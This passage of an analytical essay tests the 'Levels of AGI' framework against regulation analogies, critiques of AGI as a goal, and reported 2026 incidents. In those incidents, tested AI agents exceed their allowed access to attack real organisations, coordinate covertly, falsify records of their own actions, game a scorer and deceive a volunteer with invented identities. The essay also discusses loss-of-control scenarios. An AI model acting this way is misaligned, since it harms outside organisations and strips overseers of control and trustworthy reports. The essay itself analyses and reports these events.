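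For both categories, a company must report a serious crash within five days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Serious crashes include those involving a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and must send monthly reports of less serious crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Breaking the order can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

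The best support for Morris and colleagues' analogy is that NHTSA began overseeing driving automation before cars could drive themselves everywhere. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, manufacturers have already installed Level 2 systems in millions of vehicles, and the agency collects data on these alongside more advanced systems. It applies stricter rules to the advanced systems because they are more highly automated and some operate without drivers. But NHTSA could have drawn the same line without six levels, by asking whether the driver must pay attention all the time.

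Despite standard definitions, some companies reported Level 2 systems as more highly automated ones, or made the opposite mistake, under earlier versions of the order. The data also can't show which category is safer, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and many Level 2 cars have limited ability to send crash data to the manufacturer. AGI levels would be harder to apply because there is no agreed test for them yet.

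Britain took a different approach. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a joint report with its Scottish counterpart in January 2022. The two commissions wanted a legal test for self-driving, with a "bright line" between self-driving cars and those that merely help the driver. Their report discusses the SAE levels but introduces its own legal terms.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously using a particular feature and it can do so "safely and legally". The result depends on where and in what circumstances the vehicle will travel, so a car might pass for motorways but fail for city streets. According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent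 human drivers". An authorisation must also specify whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", someone on hand because the car can drive itself for only part of the journey.

The British test is closer to an endpoint than to a scale, but it is specific because it covers one activity, in stated conditions, and compares the vehicle with a particular kind of driver. A single threshold therefore doesn't have to obscure what regulators need to know. Much of the difficulty with AGI comes from trying to define one threshold for thousands of activities.

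The analogy has a deeper weakness, because the SAE scale mainly describes how a driver and a car divide the work, so it resembles Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale more than their capability scale. Moving from SAE Level 2 to Level 3 changes what the person behind the wheel has to do, whereas an AI system could rise from Competent to Expert by moving from the 89th to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, without changing anyone's duties.

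Critics have also questioned whether the SAE scale is as neutral as it looks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) draws on a 2021 study by Hopkins and Schwanen, who argued that the scale promotes a single, expert-led vision of the future of transport. For instance, none of its levels covers better bus service, which a city might prefer if it wanted fewer cars. The definitions can still be correct and useful for reporting crashes, but a scale can encourage people to treat movement towards its top as progress, even if its purpose was only to make communication clearer.

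### Google DeepMind's plan for Level 4

Google DeepMind has used the levels in its own planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company's researchers intend to prevent harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe contributed to both this paper and "Levels of AGI". Shah and colleagues plan for Exceptional AGI, so their scope includes chatbots, agents and some forms of AI that improve AI. They leave superintelligence for later, along with systems whose goals might drift as they learn during use.

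Shah and colleagues chose Level 4 as an illustration, not as a warning threshold. They write that "it is not possible to pinpoint a particular capability level" at which the risks will emerge, because different harms depend on different capabilities. This weakens the case for reading the levels as a timetable of dangers, although Morris and colleagues word their claims cautiously, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears. Google DeepMind tests models for particular dangerous abilities to decide when they need safeguards against misuse.

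The plan covers only some of the risks that Morris and colleagues attach to their levels. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but address only the first two. They think ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, will make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. The plan therefore doesn't cover mass job loss, the main danger that Morris and colleagues foresee at the Expert level.

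Shah and colleagues distinguish three causes of loss of control. Someone might deliberately help an AI take control (misuse), or an AI might take control against its developer's wishes (misalignment). People might also give up control gradually, without any one person or system being at fault. This part of existential risk is structural, so the plan leaves it for others to address.

Postponing work on superintelligence makes sense if researchers will have time to see new dangers coming. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's general abilities won't jump when developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. But they don't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030 and that AI will then speed up AI research.

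Their answer is to use AI to speed up safety research as well. They accept that it is hard to predict whether safety or capabilities research would gain more in the long run. If capabilities research gained much more, the time between Exceptional AGI and superintelligence might be too short to prepare.

The paper shows that a level can help a company decide what kind of system to plan for. But Shah and colleagues deliberately cover only severe harm, so the paper doesn't show that levels draw attention to near-term risks. They reason that people must act before severe harm happens, whereas for many other risks they would release technology in stages, watch for problems and then respond.

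### Does a graded AGI still make AGI the destination?

Some critics would rather drop the term AGI than define it better. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, say it is vague and helps technology executives attract money and avoid accountability. They think the promise of a machine that will solve everything makes ordinary work on social problems look unnecessary. Their examples include Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

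Hanna and Bender think the idea of AGI also influenced American policy by helping to motivate Stargate, an AI infrastructure project that President Trump and OpenAI promoted in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year. They don't show how much support for either depended on AGI. Politicians could have backed both because they wanted investment and lighter regulation for the AI products that companies were already selling.

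A graded definition could make such promises easier to question. An official who hears that AGI will solve climate change could ask which level the speaker means and what a system at that level has done. But the scale also classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", which makes an ordinary product sound like the first stage of something momentous. Hanna and Bender object to this kind of hype.

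In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one scale would be best for all three uses Morris and colleagues have in mind: comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Someone measuring progress might want to know how well a system does most tasks, while someone assessing risk may care far more about its most dangerous ability, which barely affects its general level. People who put existential risk first might also want a different scale from people who put present harms first.

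*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) develops the case against AGI as a goal. One of its 16 authors is Shiri Dori-Hacohen. She and Bucknall had argued that present AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, so someone can oppose AGI as a goal without being indifferent to existential risk. The paper identifies six "traps" that AGI makes worse. The table adds an assessment of whether levels would help with each.

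| Trap | What goes wrong | Would levels help? |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one term for different goals | Yes, if speakers specify a level |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can properly test | Only with an agreed benchmark |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Political choices pass for technical ones | Partly, if the standard states which risks it addresses |
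| Goal lottery | Money, luck or fashion determines research goals | Little; companies could compete for higher ratings |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility to postpone decisions about its purpose | Little; the scale rewards breadth without specifying a purpose |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and outside experts have no say | Only if they help to choose the tasks |

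Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss "Levels of AGI" as an example of the strongest alternative to their view. They grant that it separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks that other definitions mix together. They also accept that a standard for society as a whole could explicitly focus on specific risks, which would make its values visible. They can't rule out that an improved account of AGI would avoid the traps.

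They still reject AGI as a goal, because a single goal for the whole field conflicts with pursuing many specific ones. They add that "intelligence" and "generality" carry such strong associations that even a careful definition may encourage hype. If AI research must have one overall aim, they would want it to be to support and benefit human beings.

The best reply is that defining something doesn't mean wanting it. Governments define nuclear weapons to control them, and several large companies will keep trying to build AGI whether or not governments define it. Morris and colleagues also insist that less autonomy, or no AI at all, will sometimes be the better choice even when highly capable systems exist. A government could use their levels to decide where to stop.

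This reply answers the claim that any definition of AGI endorses it as a goal, but it is less convincing about the effects of a public scale. Companies already compete for the top scores on AI benchmarks, and a higher AGI level would be even more attractive to advertise. Policymakers can avoid some of this by asking about particular abilities. For example, a labour ministry worried about job losses could ask how well a system does the work of accountants or translators, and it would lose little by not asking about AGI. Breadth is harder to ignore when policymakers are worried about a system that could outwit its operators in many fields at once.

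## Have risks appeared at the levels where the definition placed them?

Morris and colleagues made their predictions in 2023, so by December 2026 there were three years of events to compare them with. There is no agreement on which level the models of 2026 have reached, but even a lenient rule puts GPT-6 Astra no higher than about Level 3 (Expert). If the definition placed the risks at the right levels, misuse should already be common, large job losses should be just beginning, if they have begun at all, and misalignment should still be rare.

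### AI agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from a collection called ExploitGym, and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the paper with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

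The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal answers. The evidence for this motive is their chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents stuck on them soon found a general way to cheat, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the agents had no need to fool it.

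Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

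The agents' behavior resembles the example of misalignment that Morris and colleagues attach to the top two levels, in which an AI deceives its operators to reach a badly specified goal. The agents pursued a passing score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure, and they used deception to get it. But they deceived a scoring program rather than their operators, and nothing suggests that they outperformed their operators on a broad range of tasks, as the AI in the example does.

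The numbers of agents and messages are more certain than the account of the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study, and their remit excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was describing. It had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

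Other organisations then found similar behaviour in their own tests. Anthropic reviewed its records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its own case in its *Incident Report*. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, on andreyex.ru, relays a news report of a fourth case, from October. The research company Trajectory Labs identified the agents involved as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI, whose website the agents probed, couldn't confirm which model they were.

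| Who ran the tests | Scale | Relevant conditions | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 agents in the attack | Many tasks impossible; reduced safeguards | Broke into Hugging Face, then into part of OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 runs | Models told, wrongly, that they had no internet access | Broke into three organisations |
| AISI | 10 of 122 runs | Internet access allowed; some safety filters off | Tried to get malicious code into public software |
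| Trajectory Labs | About 40 agents | Task impossible; agents told never to give up | Probed Epoch AI's live website |

Anthropic's rate is about one run in 23,500, while AISI's is one in 12. The gap is little evidence of which models are safer, because Anthropic searched a huge collection of past tests and AISI ran a single difficult challenge with internet access. AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions also weren't independent, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

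Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. That is a fair defence of how the attacks began, but it is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and that did not make it stop. A second model, Mythos 5, considered that it might be on the real internet and then talked itself out of the idea. An internal test model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. As Anthropic acknowledges, three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI judged itself more harshly, treating the Hugging Face breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

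In AISI's most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept its malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but in others, agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the task without doing so. AISI could not tell how far the agent treated the people it contacted as real.

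All four cases come from tests that pushed models hard, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour elsewhere. Later disclosures went beyond these tests but gave weaker evidence. In September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the first results of a new disclosure policy. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI thought training meant to make models resist malicious instructions might have caused this, but wasn't sure.

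Mills (2026) gives a far larger figure in *Scoop*, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Incidents under investigation may prove harmless or have ordinary causes, so this isn't a count of misaligned acts. Speculation can also inflate the record. When computer failures hit American airlines, banks and Microsoft in November 2026, the Homeland Security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators instead found problems such as a router installation and a software bug.

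### Misuse in hacking and biology

Morris and colleagues expected human misuse to be the main danger below the Expert level, and fraud and sexual deepfakes fit that prediction. More severe kinds of misuse are harder to place. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". The rating describes what the model can do, not attacks made with it, but it shows that a system's most dangerous skill can be far ahead of its overall level, whatever that level turns out to be.

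In biology, the best experiment found no such leap. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models from mid-2025 while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with AI and five without it completed the task.

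So few people succeeded that a trial of this size would probably not have shown a statistically significant difference even if AI had doubled the success rate. The results also can't be extended to the stronger models of late 2026, or to trained biologists, who might get more out of a model because they can spot its mistakes. The trial is still decent evidence that chatbots had not turned beginners into competent virologists by mid-2025.

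"Misuse" is therefore too broad a category to place on the scale. A model needs far more skill to help someone make a virus than to make a fake picture, including practical skill that people usually learn in a laboratory. The definition puts all misuse at the lower levels, so it predicts the forms that require the least skill well but gives policymakers no idea when to expect the worst ones.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

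The definition ties job losses to the Expert level. The best evidence that they have begun earlier is a Stanford study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In their August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. That gap can reflect reduced hiring as well as layoffs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. The update found no widespread displacement across the workforce.

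Other researchers have not found an effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT.

These findings can all be true. People in their early twenties are a small share of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their hiring might barely change the average across all workers. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before companies had capable agents. But the age gap by itself doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Firms that hired too many people after the pandemic may have cut junior posts first, and many of those firms are in software, which is also highly exposed to AI.

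If AI is the cause, the pattern shows a weakness in measuring systems against skilled adults. A junior programmer is usually worse than the median professional, so an employer may be able to replace one with a system that is only Competent (Level 2), or even one that reaches that standard only on the tasks juniors normally do. A senior programmer might not be replaceable until much later. Job losses would then spread upwards through the levels instead of occurring at a single level.

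### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The prediction about emotional reliance has held up best. Morris and colleagues listed one-sided relationships with AI characters as a risk when AI acts as a collaborator. They thought AI could possibly take that role with Emerging AGI (Level 1) and would likely do so with Competent AGI. Such relationships now exist on a large scale. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company claimed 800 million weekly users that month, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

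Harm from this attachment is harder to show. In a four-week experiment published in 2025 by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT, and those who used it most each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot (text or voice) and the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. A company's own estimate of attachment also depends on what it counts as attachment. The evidence that reliance appears at a low level of capability is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the harm.

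### Does misalignment belong lower on the scale?

One explanation for the incidents of 2026 is that Morris and colleagues placed misalignment at too high a level. An old case supports this. OpenAI recalls a program that learned, about ten years ago, to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It pursued an aim its makers didn't intend, though it could only steer a boat in a game. A system can evidently be misaligned at any level, and greater ability mainly increases the damage its misalignment can do.

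The spread of AI agents counts against the paper's autonomy scale, which lists misalignment as a risk that arrives with them. For every other way of working with AI, the scale gives two levels of capability, one that makes it possible and a higher one that makes it likely to work well. For agents it gives only the higher level, Exceptional AGI (Level 4) or superintelligence, and it calls autonomous personal assistants "not yet unlocked". Within three years, companies were running tens of thousands of agents at a time, using systems that probably fell well short of Level 4.

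The paper's main text is more cautious, since it ties only "many concerns" about existential risk to the top two levels. A few failures at lower levels don't refute that claim, and nobody can test it properly until a Level 4 system exists. But an official who had treated the levels as a rough timetable would have prepared for mass job losses before misaligned agents, although by December 2026 there was stronger evidence of misaligned agents than of mass job losses.

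A level also can't capture differences in how models behave. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Both are among the most capable models of 2026, and no plausible difference in their general level would explain that gap. The true difference may be smaller, because later runs used what an earlier agent had left behind. Still, how a developer trains a model probably affects how readily it deceives as much as the model's percentile among skilled adults does.

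### Strong hackers with poor judgement

Uneven capability is another possible explanation. Morris and colleagues warned about a system that learns chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, and the OpenAI agents closely fit that warning, with hacking in place of chemistry. They found previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software, but they also spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist and interfered with each other's work. Some accepted instructions from other agents without good reason to trust them.

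Mythos 5 showed a similar mixture in Anthropic's tests. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It reasoned correctly that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then took the 2026 date as proof that the internet was fake. A person skilled enough to carry out the attack would probably not have made that mistake.

Averaging such a system's abilities into one level hides the combination that makes it dangerous. A model might be at the 99th percentile in hacking, the 60th in writing and the 20th in recognising when to stop. A rating based on most tasks would depend mainly on skills like writing, but the danger comes from being good at hacking and bad at recognising when to stop. The paper partly anticipates this problem by asking developers to publish each model's mix of performance levels, which would have been more useful to OpenAI's security team than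 the overall rating.

Unevenness can't explain everything, because some of the attacks took little skill. Anthropic says its models broke into companies with basic techniques and exploited no complex weaknesses. A model as good as the median skilled hacker could presumably have done the same if its developer had given it the same access.

The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that even a full profile of one model can miss what many copies of it can do together. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a long time. Some looked for ways into other systems while others coordinated the work or built shared tools. The graded definition doesn't specify whether 1,200 copies of a model that divide up their work count as one system, or whether such a group might belong a level higher than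 each of its members.

### Autonomy before the ability to use it safely

Every serious incident in the record involved an agent working for long periods with few checks, and these conditions explain more of the pattern of incidents than capability does. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent acts as people intend and knows when to consult them, but OpenAI's agents did neither. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

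An experienced employee given an impossible assignment would probably tell a manager. The paper counts knowing when to ask for help among the metacognitive abilities a general system needs, and suggests that the higher levels of autonomy may work well only in systems that have it. On this reading, the incidents support the definition because companies gave agents a role they weren't ready for, and the predicted kind of failure followed.

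People made many of the choices that let this happen. OpenAI ran its tests with weaker safeguards than it applies to public models. AISI gave its agents internet access and later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this as models improved. Trajectory Labs wanted to see what its agents would do, so it told them never to give up. The prediction that risks below the Expert level stem mostly from human actions would be almost impossible to refute if such decisions counted in its favour, because people decide how to build and test every AI system.

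Developers also don't always choose how much autonomy a system has. OpenAI had not allowed its agents to communicate with each other or attack other companies, but they used their skill at hacking to do both. Once a system can bypass its developer's limits, its capability partly determines its autonomy, and regulators can't rely on the level of autonomy that the developer reports. AISI's agents, by contrast, already had internet access and did not try to escape their test environment, so a stricter limit on access would have prevented the harm that AISI feared.

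### How close did the agents come to an existential risk?

The definition's defenders could also reply that none of this is existential risk in the paper's sense, since the damage was limited and people stopped the agents. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. That conclusion covers only the danger from AI that automates AI research, and METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that danger.

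Hindustan Times reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the summer's events a "significant loss of control". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents came close to this for a time. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening. The agents re-established their message board on 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. The same day, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI then shut down the tests and locked away the research model, which people could not do in an existential loss of control.

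To make such an episode permanent, agents would have to stay hidden for much longer, control enough computers to keep running, and survive a determined effort to remove them. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to fool a scoring program, not hiding from people over the long term. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei has warned that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster of that size would meet Shevlane and colleagues' definition of an extreme risk, but humanity could recover from it.

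## Does the level of a risk show how urgent it is?

Even if every risk had appeared at the level where Morris and colleagues placed it, policymakers would still have to decide which to deal with first. The levels put risks roughly in the order they are expected to arrive, but urgency also depends on how likely a risk is, how much damage it would do, whether people could reverse the damage, and how long they need to prepare. A risk expected only at Level 5 can therefore deserve money and staff before one expected at Level 3.

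### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Multiplying a risk's likelihood by its severity, the usual way to combine them, gives its expected harm. Suppose a government is comparing two risks over the next ten years. Faulty diagnostic software has an 80% chance of killing 50,000 hospital patients, so its expected harm is 40,000 deaths. The government's advisers also estimate a one in 1,000 chance that someone will use AI to design a virus that kills 100 million people. The virus's expected harm is 100,000 deaths, so it ranks first, even though it will probably never exist.

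The ranking depends heavily on the advisers' estimate for the virus:

| Chance of the virus | Expected deaths from the virus | Expected deaths from the software | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | Virus |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 | Virus |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | Software |

The two risks are equal if the chance is one in 2,500. The advisers only need to know whether the chance is above or below that figure. But they may not be able to tell even that, because nobody can observe thousands of decades with advanced AI and count the pandemics.

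Risk managers commonly rank risks this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000, which recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. The method applies one measure to present harms and existential risks, and it makes people state their assumptions. A government that spent its whole budget on the software would be acting as though the virus were very unlikely or impossible to prevent, even if it never wrote down a probability.

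Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm can still waste money, because some risks are easier to reduce than others. If spending £10 million on testing the software would halve its death toll, that would save 20,000 expected lives. If spending the same sum on the virus would make it only a tenth less likely, that would save 10,000. The money should then go to testing the software first, even though the software's expected harm is smaller.

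A more basic objection is that the probabilities are too poorly founded to support a ranking. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, and that official reviews have conceded that assessments based on likelihood fail for this kind of risk. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The highest estimate is 35 times the lowest, and a tenfold change was enough to reverse the invented ranking.

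According to Mengesha and colleagues, the British government's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. The government correctly expected a pandemic, ranking influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but in planning for influenza it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but a range of estimates is sometimes enough to rank the risks. If all the advisers put the chance of the virus between one in 100 and one in 1,000, its expected harm is greater than the software's, whichever of them is right. If their estimates run from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the government can't rank the two risks by expected harm and needs some other reason to choose.

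Whether a harm can be reversed can help show how urgent a risk is. A government that underestimates job losses can raise unemployment benefits later and pay for retraining, but it may never get to correct its mistake if it underestimates the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. It therefore makes sense to deal with the irreversible risk first when two risks have similar expected harm. A simple count of expected deaths also leaves out the future generations who would never live if humanity died out.

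### When preparation has to start

A risk becomes urgent once preparing for it would take at least as long as the time left. Suppose a government expects AI to reach Level 3 in two years and cause sudden job losses, and needs one year to set up a fund for the people affected. It can wait a year before starting. Suppose it also expects AI to reach Level 5 in six years, and that the international inspections needed to keep a superintelligence under control would take eight years to negotiate and build. That work should have begun two years ago, so the Level 5 risk is more urgent even though it is expected four years later.

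The example assumes that the government knows when each level will arrive. The table shows what happens if AI advances at a different speed but the preparations still take the same amount of time.

| Speed of AI progress | Latest start for Level 3 | Latest start for Level 5 | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as expected | Now | Five years ago | Level 5 |
| As expected | In one year | Two years ago | Level 5 |
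| Half as fast as expected | In three years | In four years | Level 3 |

In this example, the order of the levels matches the order of urgency only if progress is slow. The faster AI advances, the more it matters how long the preparations take, and a level doesn't show that.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preparation times also vary between fields. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. In computer security, by contrast, AI could speed up defence as well as attack. A biological risk may therefore need attention earlier than a cyber risk expected at the same time.

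Starting late is usually still better than not starting, since half-built inspections might catch something. But a government that starts early could spend years preparing for the wrong kind of system, because nobody knows what a superintelligence would look like. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of disaster scenarios that American planners wrote in the mid-2000s. Long after the threats had changed, those scenarios still shaped the list of skills the country was supposed to have. If a Level 5 risk is extremely unlikely, being two years late in preparing for it may also not matter.

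### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues compared a wide range of AI risks over the same period, the five years to 2030. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

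The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five grades of severity, according to how likely they thought each grade was. MIT FutureTech, which published the data, defines a "substantial" harm, the third grade, as one that could kill up to 99 people, and a "severe" harm as one that could kill up to a million. A "catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts used the highest grade that applied.

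They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are, and in the second they also adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards. These were the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
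| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The first two risks overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both.

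This ranking doesn't follow the order of the levels. Morris and colleagues expect deliberate misuse mainly at the lower levels and associate the concentration of power with the most autonomous systems, but the ranking puts the two side by side. It also puts false information, already a familiar harm, close behind the threats that worry people most about advanced AI.

The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Average severity also differs from expected harm, because grades one point apart represent very unequal losses. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 10,000 people (grade 4), and another has an equal chance of killing 50 people (grade 3) or 10 million (grade 5). Both have an average severity of 4, but the second has an expected death toll of about 5 million, 500 times as high as the first.

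AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones didn't make the experts' top five risks, but they gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than for false information. A government most concerned about extreme harm would therefore rank this risk above false information, even though the experts rated it less severe on average.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. That supports doing much more about AI risks in general, but it is little help in deciding where to begin, because most of the risks reach that threshold.

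It would also be wrong to combine these chances as if the risks were independent, because a single event, such as a cyberattack by a misaligned AI with dangerous capabilities, could count under several headings. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the overall chance, and they warn against inferring a high one from the separate figures.

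The estimates may be too high for several reasons. Specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The respondents were also rating their own fields. When Saeri and colleagues let everyone choose three top concerns from the whole list, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity. But the survey ended months before the attack on Hugging Face, and knowing about the attack might have led respondents to raise some of their estimates.

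The figures are not estimates of existential risk either. Both human extinction and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would count as catastrophic, so the study can't show how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is a risk to humanity's survival.

The panel's second scenario gives a rough idea of which risks safeguards could reduce. The chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, while environmental harm stayed at 12%, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. But the experts may have imagined different safeguards, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what they would cost or how long they would take to put in place. The study estimates likelihood and severity, but a government would also need to know preparation times to decide what to start first.

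### How quickly could AI pass through the levels?

The levels are most useful for planning if each lasts long enough for people to foresee the next set of risks and prepare. Chan and colleagues think this time could shrink drastically in an "intelligence explosion", by which they mean recursive self-improvement so fast that years of progress take months or less. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of modern AI) and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

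Once AI did all AI research, each improvement would in effect enlarge the research workforce, but new discoveries would also tend to get harder. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these two forces as a number, *r*:

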